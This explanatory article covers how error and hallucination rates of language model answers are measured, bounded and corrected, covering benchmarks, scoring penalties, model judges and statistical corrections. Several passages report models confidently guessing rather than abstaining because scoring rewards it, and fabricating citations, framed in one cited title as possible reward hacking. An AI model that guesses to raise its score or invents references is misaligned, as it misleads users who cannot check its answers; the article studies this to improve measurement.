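# How error rates of language model answers to unseen questions are measured and bounded

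## What counts as an error, and what a rate on unseen questions means

A language model is a computer program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time, computing the probability of each possible continuation and picking one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and people often use them to look up facts. Researchers use the term "open-domain question answering" for answering factual questions on any subject, with or without a search tool. The error rate is the share of answers in a stated population that are factually wrong. Most answers go unchecked, so the rate has to be estimated from the few that are checked. How well the estimate applies to new questions depends on what the checker counted as wrong and how closely the checked questions resemble the new ones.

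### Where answers come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It learns common patterns such as spelling and grammar almost perfectly, but is often less accurate on isolated facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares country capitals, which appear often in training text and which models rarely get wrong, with people's birthdays, many of which appear once or never. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a newly pretrained model will tend to supply a date even if the right one never appeared in its training text, because dates follow such words.

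Later stages of training reduce this, and a model can learn to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it doesn't know. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, most of the tests developers use to compare models give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses. They asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" None abstained, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

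A model can also store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. The models first had to continue the original passage, cut off just before the fact. They then had to answer differently worded questions about the fact in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95–98% of the facts in the original passages, but could not recall 25–33% of facts when answering questions without intermediate reasoning. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. A model that answers a question correctly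 may therefore still get the reversed question wrong.

Many products add a search tool. The system sends queries to a search engine and gives the model the returned text to use in writing its answer. This helps a great deal with short factual questions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its new base model, describes a comparison in which a smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it. The model still composes the answer itself rather than copying it from the source, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database of publications may still corrupt the details as it processes the search results.

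Current models are "fluent by default", in the words of Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, and a wrong answer stated with confidence gives the reader no cue to check it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They asked each question once in full and once with its key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging was a weak guide to which answers were wrong, scoring only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The high error rates reflect prompts with missing information and reasoning at its lowest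 setting, so they should not be assumed to apply to a leading product. The weak link between hedging and correctness is the more useful finding, because a reader with no reference to check an answer against can judge it only by its tone.

### Four faults under one name

These failures are usually called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", but usage is much looser than that. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In the wider sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. This covers at least four faults, which differ in what a checker compares the answer against.

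The error rate counts false answers, meaning those that conflict with the facts. In practice, the checker compares each answer with a reference text or answer key and assumes that the reference is right. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that departs from the training data or the user's input, so a model that faithfully repeats a mistake in its training text gives a false answer without hallucinating. This distinction helps developers look for the cause of an error, but the user gets a wrong answer in either case.

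A claim that the cited source does not support may still be true. Suppose an assistant gives the year a bridge opened and links to a page that mentions only the bridge's length. The citation doesn't support the year, but the year may still be correct. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compare two standards for such cases in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it makes any claim that goes beyond what the reference supports. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific factual claim that is untrue. Both standards pass a bare correct answer, and both fail an answer that is plainly wrong or that adds a false detail to a correct one. They differ on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, which only the faithfulness standard marks as a hallucination.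 Missing support is common where people have checked for it. On ALCE, an older test of answers with citations, even the best systems supplied complete support for only about half of their answers.

A claim also counts as an error if it contradicts the user's own document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019. The summary is judged against the document even if the document is mistaken, so a summary that silently corrected it would be true but unfaithful. The "document" can be as short as the question itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2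 or 3, although the word has only one.

An invented reference names a paper, book or court case that does not exist. An audit described in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) flagged thousands of suspected cases in published biomedical papers, including an article on urinary-diversion surgery with 18 fabricated references out of 30. Misstating a real reference is a separate error. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which 18% of GPT-4's citations were wholly fabricated and 24% of the real ones had substantive mistakes, such as a wrong volume or page number. Newer models do not always fabricate fewer references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which asked open models research questions in mathematics without web access, found that the fake share of references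 rose from 10.2% to 20.1% between two generations of DeepSeek and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% between two of the larger Qwen models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a fabricated citation looks just as well supported as a real one to anyone who does not check it.

One assistant can therefore have four quite different "hallucination rates" at once. A low rate of invented references does not show that few answers are false, and a true answer can cite an invented reference.

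### What a rate belongs to

Even after we define what counts as an error, a phrase like "the error rate of GPT-5" is incomplete, because the rate also depends on the model's setting, the population of questions it answers, and the date.

The setting includes whether the model can search, how long it may reason and what instructions it has received. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored Claude 4.5 Opus at 30.6% accuracy on questions answered from memory, 73.2% on questions answered with search, and 62.1% on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and it need not equal 100% minus the error rate, because an abstention is neither right nor wrong. The three tests used different questions, so the setting does not explain all of the difference between the scores. Charts that OpenAI published for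 its 2025 model gpt-5-thinking allow a cleaner comparison, because they cover the same three public question sets with and without web browsing. Hallucination rates were 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% with browsing off and, in the same order, 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with browsing on.

The error rate also depends on the questions. On real ChatGPT traffic, still with browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the model's claims were incorrect, more than four times the highest of those three rates. Differences in marking may explain part of the gap, but test questions differ from the questions users ask in a day, so there is no reason to expect the same rate from both. Subject matter alone can change the rate. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested missed 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones. Test designers also choose hard questions on purpose. For the memory test in the FACTS suite,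 Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that had proved difficult for a group of open models, which is sensible for ranking models but makes the score a poor description of ordinary use.

The checked sample is the set of answers that somebody compared with a reference source. The target population is the set of questions, with their frequencies, that the error rate is meant to describe. Frequencies matter because a question that a thousand people ask should count more than one that a single person asks. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the questions tested differ from the questions later asked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a similar distinction in its 2026 guidance on evaluating AI systems. NIST's *New Report* explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across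 the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a selection from that universe. Neither measure covers questions of a different kind.

The date matters because companies change products without renaming them. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT and cautioned in its update notes that scores from earlier reports "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, since graders and datasets had also changed. Facts change too, so an answer naming a city's mayor may be right in October and wrong in December even if the model hasn't changed.

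### Estimates, bounds and single answers

An estimate is a best guess at the rate, which can be too high or too low. An upper bound is a figure the rate does not exceed, and a lower bound is one it does not fall below. A statistical bound carries a stated level of confidence and holds only under conditions on how the sample was drawn, while a theoretical bound holds only under the assumptions of its proof.

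Readers easily confuse lower bounds, upper bounds and estimates of an error rate. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. This lower bound is compatible with a rate of 20% or 90%, so it doesn't show that the rate is small. A person deciding whether to rely on an assistant usually needs an upper bound, but vendors and testers mostly publish estimates.

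An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread across questions. A 2% rate could mean that every question has a 2% chance of a wrong answer each time it is asked, or that 98 questions in 100 are always answered correctly and the other two never are. Real systems fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the task. In a NIST example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, results were fairly consistent for each question and varied more between questions. Results on the same question were less consistent when the models judged whether logical arguments were valid, so asking again would expose more of the errors on that task than on the word problems. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction between factual errors that some rewording of the question corrects and those that persist through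 every rewording they tried.

Any given answer is already either right or wrong. To give it a probability of being wrong, we have to use the error rate of some group it belongs to, such as all of the assistant's answers or only its answers about minor painters. Different groups give different probabilities, and the overall average is only the rate for the broadest group.

### The library

A hypothetical public library offers its readers an assistant built on a language model. The staff check 300 of the assistant's answers against an encyclopedia and find that 6, or 2%, are wrong. Three of the wrong answers are to the 270 questions about common subjects, and the other three are to the 30 questions about obscure ones. The staff want to know what they can conclude about tomorrow's questions.

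The 300 answers are the checked sample, the encyclopedia is the reference source, and tomorrow's questions, weighted by how often readers ask each one, are the target population. Assuming that the assistant never abstained, that the staff made no marking mistakes, and that they counted only false answers as errors, not true details missing from the encyclopedia, exactly 2% of the 300 answers were wrong. For tomorrow's questions, 2% is at most an estimate of the error rate, and neither an upper nor a lower bound. The 30 obscure questions seem a better guide for a reader who will ask about a forgotten sixteenth-century printer, though 30 is a small sample. Other readers will ask about topics the encyclopedia doesn't cover, and the staff have checked no answers on those.

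## Question sets and scoring rules

Most published error rates for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with an answer key and a scoring rule. The tester gives the model every question with the same instructions, compares each reply with the key, and marks it as correct, wrong, partly correct or abstained. The error rate is the number of wrong replies divided by a chosen total. Because every step involves a choice, two careful testers can report very different rates for the same model.

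### Choosing questions and fixing the answers

OpenAI released SimpleQA, an influential set of 4,326 short factual questions, in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote the questions. Each needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. An annotator could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, and had to ask for the city instead. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the finished questions. The question or its answer key was at fault in 2.8% of cases, so even a perfect model would score only about 97%. One question, for example, had two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce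 appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

The questions also had to be hard. Annotators saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. This helps to separate strong models, but it also raises the measured error rate without making the models any less reliable. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, or 2%, and three other models get another 30 wrong between them. If a tester keeps only the 50 questions that at least one of the four models got wrong, the first model's error rate on those is 20 in 50, or 40%.

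A year later a Google team rebuilt the set. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found many near-duplicates in the original, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 in stages:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their content | 1,855 |
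| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Resolve or remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Discard questions that every leading model tested got right | 1,000 |

The last two stages had opposite effects on the scores. Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% when they corrected the answer key and allowed a margin on numerical answers, then fell to 55.6% when they removed the easy questions.

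Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used a system built on GPT-5 to write questions for its benchmark AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The system takes facts from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it revises or discards ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also ran the questions on models from many developers to make sure that the final set was hard enough.

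The first version had 6,000 questions. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed saturated questions (those that current models answer too reliably to distinguish between the models), withdrew 600 that it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Benchmarks now often need such revisions because, as Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* finds, tests meant to stay difficult for years saturate within months. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original because the easy questions are gone, so comparing a score from 2025 with one from December 2026 does not show how far error rates have fallen.

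A tester can also start from what people want to know. For the memory test in the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues began with questions that many users had shown interest in, then filtered them for difficulty. They also required Wikipedia to support every answer, so that the fact was probably in a model's training data.

### Prompting and sorting the replies

The instructions affect how often a model guesses. AA-Omniscience allows no search tool and asks for only the answer. Its prompt tells the model to say so if it does not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

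Another language model then grades each reply. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the four grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, for which the answer key gives 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the requested precision, and "28.0" is wrong. If the model says it isn't certain without checking a source, the reply counts as an abstention.

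SimpleQA has no partial grade, so its graders need rules for borderline replies. The original rule required a number to match the key to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues revised the key to give a range for some numerical questions. For example, 8,282 UN Volunteers served in 2019, and any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now passes, which changed the grade of one reply of 8,333 from wrong to correct. They also changed how hedging is graded. A reply that offered three possible pairs of names for the Obamas' daughters without choosing one was originally graded wrong, but now counts as not attempted. This change lowers a model's error rate even if its replies stay the same. Graders also make mistakes, and when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August 2026, scores on its combined index rose slightly.

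### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Claude Fable 5.2, set to maximum effort, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of December 2026, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. It gave partial answers or abstained on the other 9%.

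We can divide those wrong answers by three different totals. The model answered 12% of all questions wrong. If partial answers are few, it attempted about 91% of the questions and got 12/91, or 13%, of those wrong. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 12/21, or 57%, of those. Since the published figures are whole numbers, the 12% could be anything from 11% to 13%, and the 57% from about 51% to 63%.

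Artificial Analysis calls the last of these measures the "hallucination rate". It is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an abstention, when it doesn't give the right one. Fable's rate of 57% is more than four times the chance that one of its answers on this test is wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate on the same test, 4%. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. The share not answered correctly cannot exceed 100%, so each model answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Three settings of Fable hold the top three places for accuracy, the lowest at 77%, so each Gemini model failed to give a correct answer to at least about 23% of the questions. It therefore answered at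 least 0.04 × 23%, or about 0.9%, of all questions wrongly. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical model with the same 4% rate, an accuracy of 60% and no partial answers.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 79% | 60% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 12% | 1.6% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 13% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 4% |
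| Partial or abstained, of all questions | 9% | 38.4% |

The hypothetical model gives far fewer wrong answers, but it leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user has another source to consult.

This hallucination rate can also move in the opposite direction from the error rate. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40 has a hallucination rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the questions on which it abstained, the rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although it still gives only 10 wrong answers. In the library's sample of 300, six answers were wrong and the assistant never abstained, so the error rate is 2% and this hallucination rate is 6/6, or 100%.

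### How penalties change guessing

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They proposed that benchmarks stop rewarding guesses by stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer would earn 1 point and an abstention would earn 0.

To see why this works, suppose a model's answer has a probability q of being right. The expected score from giving it is

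q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence q is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer only in that case. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model that is 70% confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score at 70% confidence is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 and the model should abstain. At 95% confidence it should answer, since the expected score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.

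AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. A model can therefore raise its expected net score by answering when it is only 51% likely to be right. That would be a poor policy for a question about a drug dose. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless worry that the penalty is harsh. In their first results, published in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. They suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point, which would lower t to one third.

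Changing the penalty can reverse a ranking. On the net score, Fable beats the hypothetical model in the table by 67 to 58.4. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 points, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and the hypothetical model 60 − 9 × 1.6 = 45.6. This assumes that neither model changes its replies, but a model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more often. That is one reason to put the threshold in the prompt. AA-Omniscience's prompt makes clear that a wrong answer is worse than an abstention, but doesn't specify how much worse.

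SimpleQA's F-score also has a built-in confidence threshold, above which guessing raises a model's expected score. The formula is 2c/(2c + 2i + n), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, wrong and unattempted questions. Attempting one more question adds 2 to the denominator, where abstaining adds 1, and adds 2q to the expected numerator, where q is the probability that the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever q exceeds roughly half the model's current F-score, a lower threshold than the 50% that Wei and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% in 2024 and could have improved it with any guess that was more than about 19% likely to be right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly as well, at 35.0%, but answered only 36.1% of the questions wrongly, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o, because it abstained on 35% of them.

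### Conversations and cited claims

People often ask follow-up questions and want more than a name or a date, so *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models under those conditions. The team wrote or collected 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. After each reply, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. Each conversation has three rounds, and in every round the prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

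For the legal, research and medical questions, a judging system splits each reply into separate claims and, according to the *HalluHard* project page, samples five of them. It searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, the citation is wrong, or the source doesn't support the claim. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that never change. Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the system judges each reply as a whole and looks for software packages and functions that don't exist.

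Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the February 2026 results, at about 30% with web search and 60% without it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Newer models have since replaced both. Search helped Opus 4.5 more with finding real sources than with reporting them accurately. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

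These figures count a true claim with a poor citation as a failure, so they don't measure how often answers are false. Most of them are also shares of claims, and the share of replies with at least one failure can be much higher. If 30% of claims fail and each reply contains five claims, the failures could all fall in 30% of the replies or be spread so that every reply has at least one. If claims failed independently, about 83% of replies (1 − 0.7⁵) would contain at least one failure.

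On the tasks with citations, hallucination rates rose in later rounds, a problem that single questions would miss. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first round reappeared later, since each new reply builds on the earlier ones. Rates fell on the programming tasks, perhaps because the requests became narrower as the conversation went on. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about things the testers had invented, but gave wrong answers far more often about obscure things that exist, such as rarely cited papers and works in local galleries. A test that used only invented names would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is on obscure subjects.

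### Why rankings disagree

Some disagreements come from the scoring rule alone. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 55.6% and Claude Opus 4 had 28.3%. They were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted (55.9% for Gemini and 54.1% for Claude), but Gemini attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude only 35.5%. Gemini therefore gave wrong answers to 43.6% of all questions and Claude to 16.3%. If we score the same replies with a penalty for wrong answers, Gemini stays ahead until the penalty reaches about 1.3 points per wrong answer, and Claude leads beyond that.

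A benchmark's mix of subjects can also affect which model ranks first. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in both health and science, so more medical questions could have changed the overall winner. Search can remove most of the differences between models on easy-to-find facts. Fan and colleagues cite a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search, close to the maximum that faults in the answer key allow, but models with search still score differently on HalluHard.

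Difficulty filters can also favour some models over others. SimpleQA's annotators selected questions that OpenAI's own models had failed. Wei and colleagues tested Claude partly to see whether the questions were also hard for other developers' models, and they were. To build SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues at several stages preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and the next Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. The filter may have caused some of these drops, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successor to Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored half a point higher.

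An older model can have a lower hallucination rate than newer ones. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks replies against a reference model of a small world. On its hard part, which consists of the 12 settings where models did worst, OpenAI's older o3 had an average hallucination rate of 15.5%, against 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for o3 ranged from 0% to 31% across those settings, so a slightly different selection could easily have changed the order.

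## Checking answers against a reference and correcting for the checker's mistakes

The checker that compares answers with a reference source can be a simple program, a person or another language model (a model judge), and all three make mistakes. If we know how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, we can correct the measured error rate, but the correction adds uncertainty.

### Marking short answers

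String matching, in which a program compares the text of the answer with the key, takes the least work. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a title as a hallucination if it was not in the catalogue. Exact matching found only 49.6% of the titles that a human annotator confirmed were in the catalogue, because models often give alternate titles. A popular looser rule, which accepts a title if it contains all the words of some catalogue entry, accepted 27 of the 41 toys that the annotator had judged missing. On the same recommendations, the choice of matching rule changed the measured hallucination rate for toys more than tenfold.

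Ravikumar settled on a model judge, which wrongly accepted 8 of 201 titles and wrongly rejected 16. The 8 wrong acceptances offset 8 of the wrong rejections, so the overall rate moved by only 4 percentage points. A checker can therefore be unreliable on single answers and still give a good estimate of the rate. But the mistakes may not cancel out on a different set, because that depends on the mix of answers.

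A model judge with an answer key can recognize correct answers in different wordings, but it grades borderline replies inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade each reply ten times and read the replies on which its grades varied most. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The answer in the key was 200, and a model had answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. The researchers revised the instructions so that the judge would grade only the part of a reply that answers the question and ignore additions that don't contradict the key. A reply can therefore be marked correct even if it adds a false detail.

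Other methods are usually judged against human checkers, but human checkers struggle with difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in the specialists' own fields. The team hid claims with known answers among the rest, and four in five of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of review, in which they weighed evidence from AI checkers that disagreed with the existing verdicts.

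### Splitting long answers into claims

A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others, so checkers often split it up. FActScore, released in 2023, divides a biography into statements that each contain a single piece of information, checks each one against a source, and reports the share that the source supports. SAFE, from 2024, extended the method to other subjects. It rewrites vague statements so that they make sense on their own, drops irrelevant ones, and checks the rest with web searches.

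Several newer tools try to fix weaknesses in these two. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and reads the surrounding sentences to identify who a word like "she" refers to. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact skips searches for some claims it can already judge confidently, and reads longer passages where other tools read search snippets. Huang and colleagues' checker reads the whole report for context and queries each document it finds with follow-up questions. On their benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE.

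Scoring answers by the share of their claims that are supported favours short answers. A biography with two claims, both supported, scores 100%, while one with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%. Some tests therefore also measure recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target number and capped at 100%. With a target of 20, the short biography has a recall of 10% and the long one 90%. The harmonic mean of the two measures is then 18% for the short biography and 90% for the long one. Changing the target can change which model scores higher.

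Splitting can also change what a claim means. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that FActScore-style splitting often divides claims too finely and weakens their qualifiers and attributions. For example, "A newspaper reported that the bridge was unsafe" might become "the bridge was unsafe", which can be false when the original is true. Amatya and colleagues compared five published methods for making models more factual and found that checkers gave credit for supported claims that had nothing to do with the question. When these were removed, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 points. Changing the evidence source, the recall target or the judge affected the scores more than any of the five methods did.

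### When the reference is wrong or silent

If the answer key is wrong, the checker fails correct answers and passes answers that repeat the key's mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that such mistakes spread because developers of newer benchmarks reuse questions from older ones and assume the old answers are correct. It also found questions with no single best answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to find both problems without having people reread a whole benchmark. Four language models mark every item, and people review only the labels that look wrong or ambiguous.

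Huang and colleagues point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively, so a claim can match its source and still be false. Conversely, a checker that relies on an old encyclopedia may mark an up-to-date answer wrong.

A reference may also cover only some of the possible errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer had adopted one particular false claim. People reviewed 25 answers that were labelled as avoiding that claim but that a model judge had flagged. They found that 22 contained some other error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. A tester relying on the labels alone would have counted all 25 as false alarms and concluded that the judge was too strict.

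Sometimes the reference doesn't cover an answer. Suppose the library's encyclopedia had not covered 30 of the 300 answers, and that 6 of the other 270 were wrong. Leaving out the 30 gives an error rate of 2.2%, but the true error rate among all 300 could be anywhere from 2%, if all 30 are right, to 12%, if all are wrong. A second reference source would narrow that range, but a larger sample checked against the same encyclopedia would not.

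### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, q1, which is the probability that it passes a correct answer, and its specificity, q0, which is the probability that it rejects a wrong one.

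Let θ be the assistant's true accuracy. The judge passes two groups of answers: correct ones, which make up θ × q1 of the total, and wrong ones that it fails to catch, which make up (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The raw share judged correct, p, is their sum:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = (1 − q0) + θ(q0 + q1 − 1).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

The judge would pass a share 1 − q0 of the answers if all were wrong, and a share q1 if all were right. The numerator is p minus the first share, and the denominator is the second share minus the first. Their ratio is the true accuracy. The formula works only if the judge passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

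Suppose a judge passes 91% of an assistant's answers, which suggests an error rate of 9%. If the judge is strict, with q1 = 0.97 and q0 = 0.90, the implied true accuracy is 0.81/0.87, or 93.1%, and the error rate is 6.9%. If the judge is lenient, with q1 = 0.99 and q0 = 0.70, the implied true accuracy is 0.61/0.69, or 88.4%, and the error rate is 11.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, the strict judge rejects about 28 correct ones and passes about 7 wrong ones, so it makes the assistant look worse than it is. The lenient judge rejects about 9 correct answers but passes about 35 wrong ones.

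*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation in the other direction, to test whether the error rate is below some limit. If the limit is 5%, the strict judge should flag 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.05, or 7.35%, of the answers from an assistant with exactly that error rate. The tester then checks whether the flagged share is convincingly below 7.35%.

### How many human labels the correction needs

In practice we have to estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. For n answers marked only by the judge, plus m1 correct and m0 wrong answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

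[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, so the number of human labels limits the precision. With the strict judge, an unlimited number of judged answers and 200 randomly chosen answers labeled by humans (about 186 correct and 14 wrong), the estimated error rate is 6.9% plus or minus 2.9 points. With 50 labels, the margin doubles to 5.8 points and the interval runs from about 1% to 13%. Even that interval is optimistic, because the estimate of q0 would be based on only three or four wrong answers.

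Lee and colleagues found that about 200 labelled cases were needed for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points in one setting. The judge had q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 and passed 30% of answers, and half of the labelled answers were correct. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected accuracy is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0, and cutting off the impossible values below zero shortens the interval. If the same judge passed 70% of answers, their formula would give more than 500 labels. An interval 10 points wide is also little use for telling a 2% error rate from a 5% one.

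### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average without estimating q0 and q1. People mark a random sample of answers from the population of interest, and the judge marks those answers and many more. On the shared sample, the judge's average mark minus the human average estimates the judge's bias. We subtract this estimate from the judge's average on the larger set.

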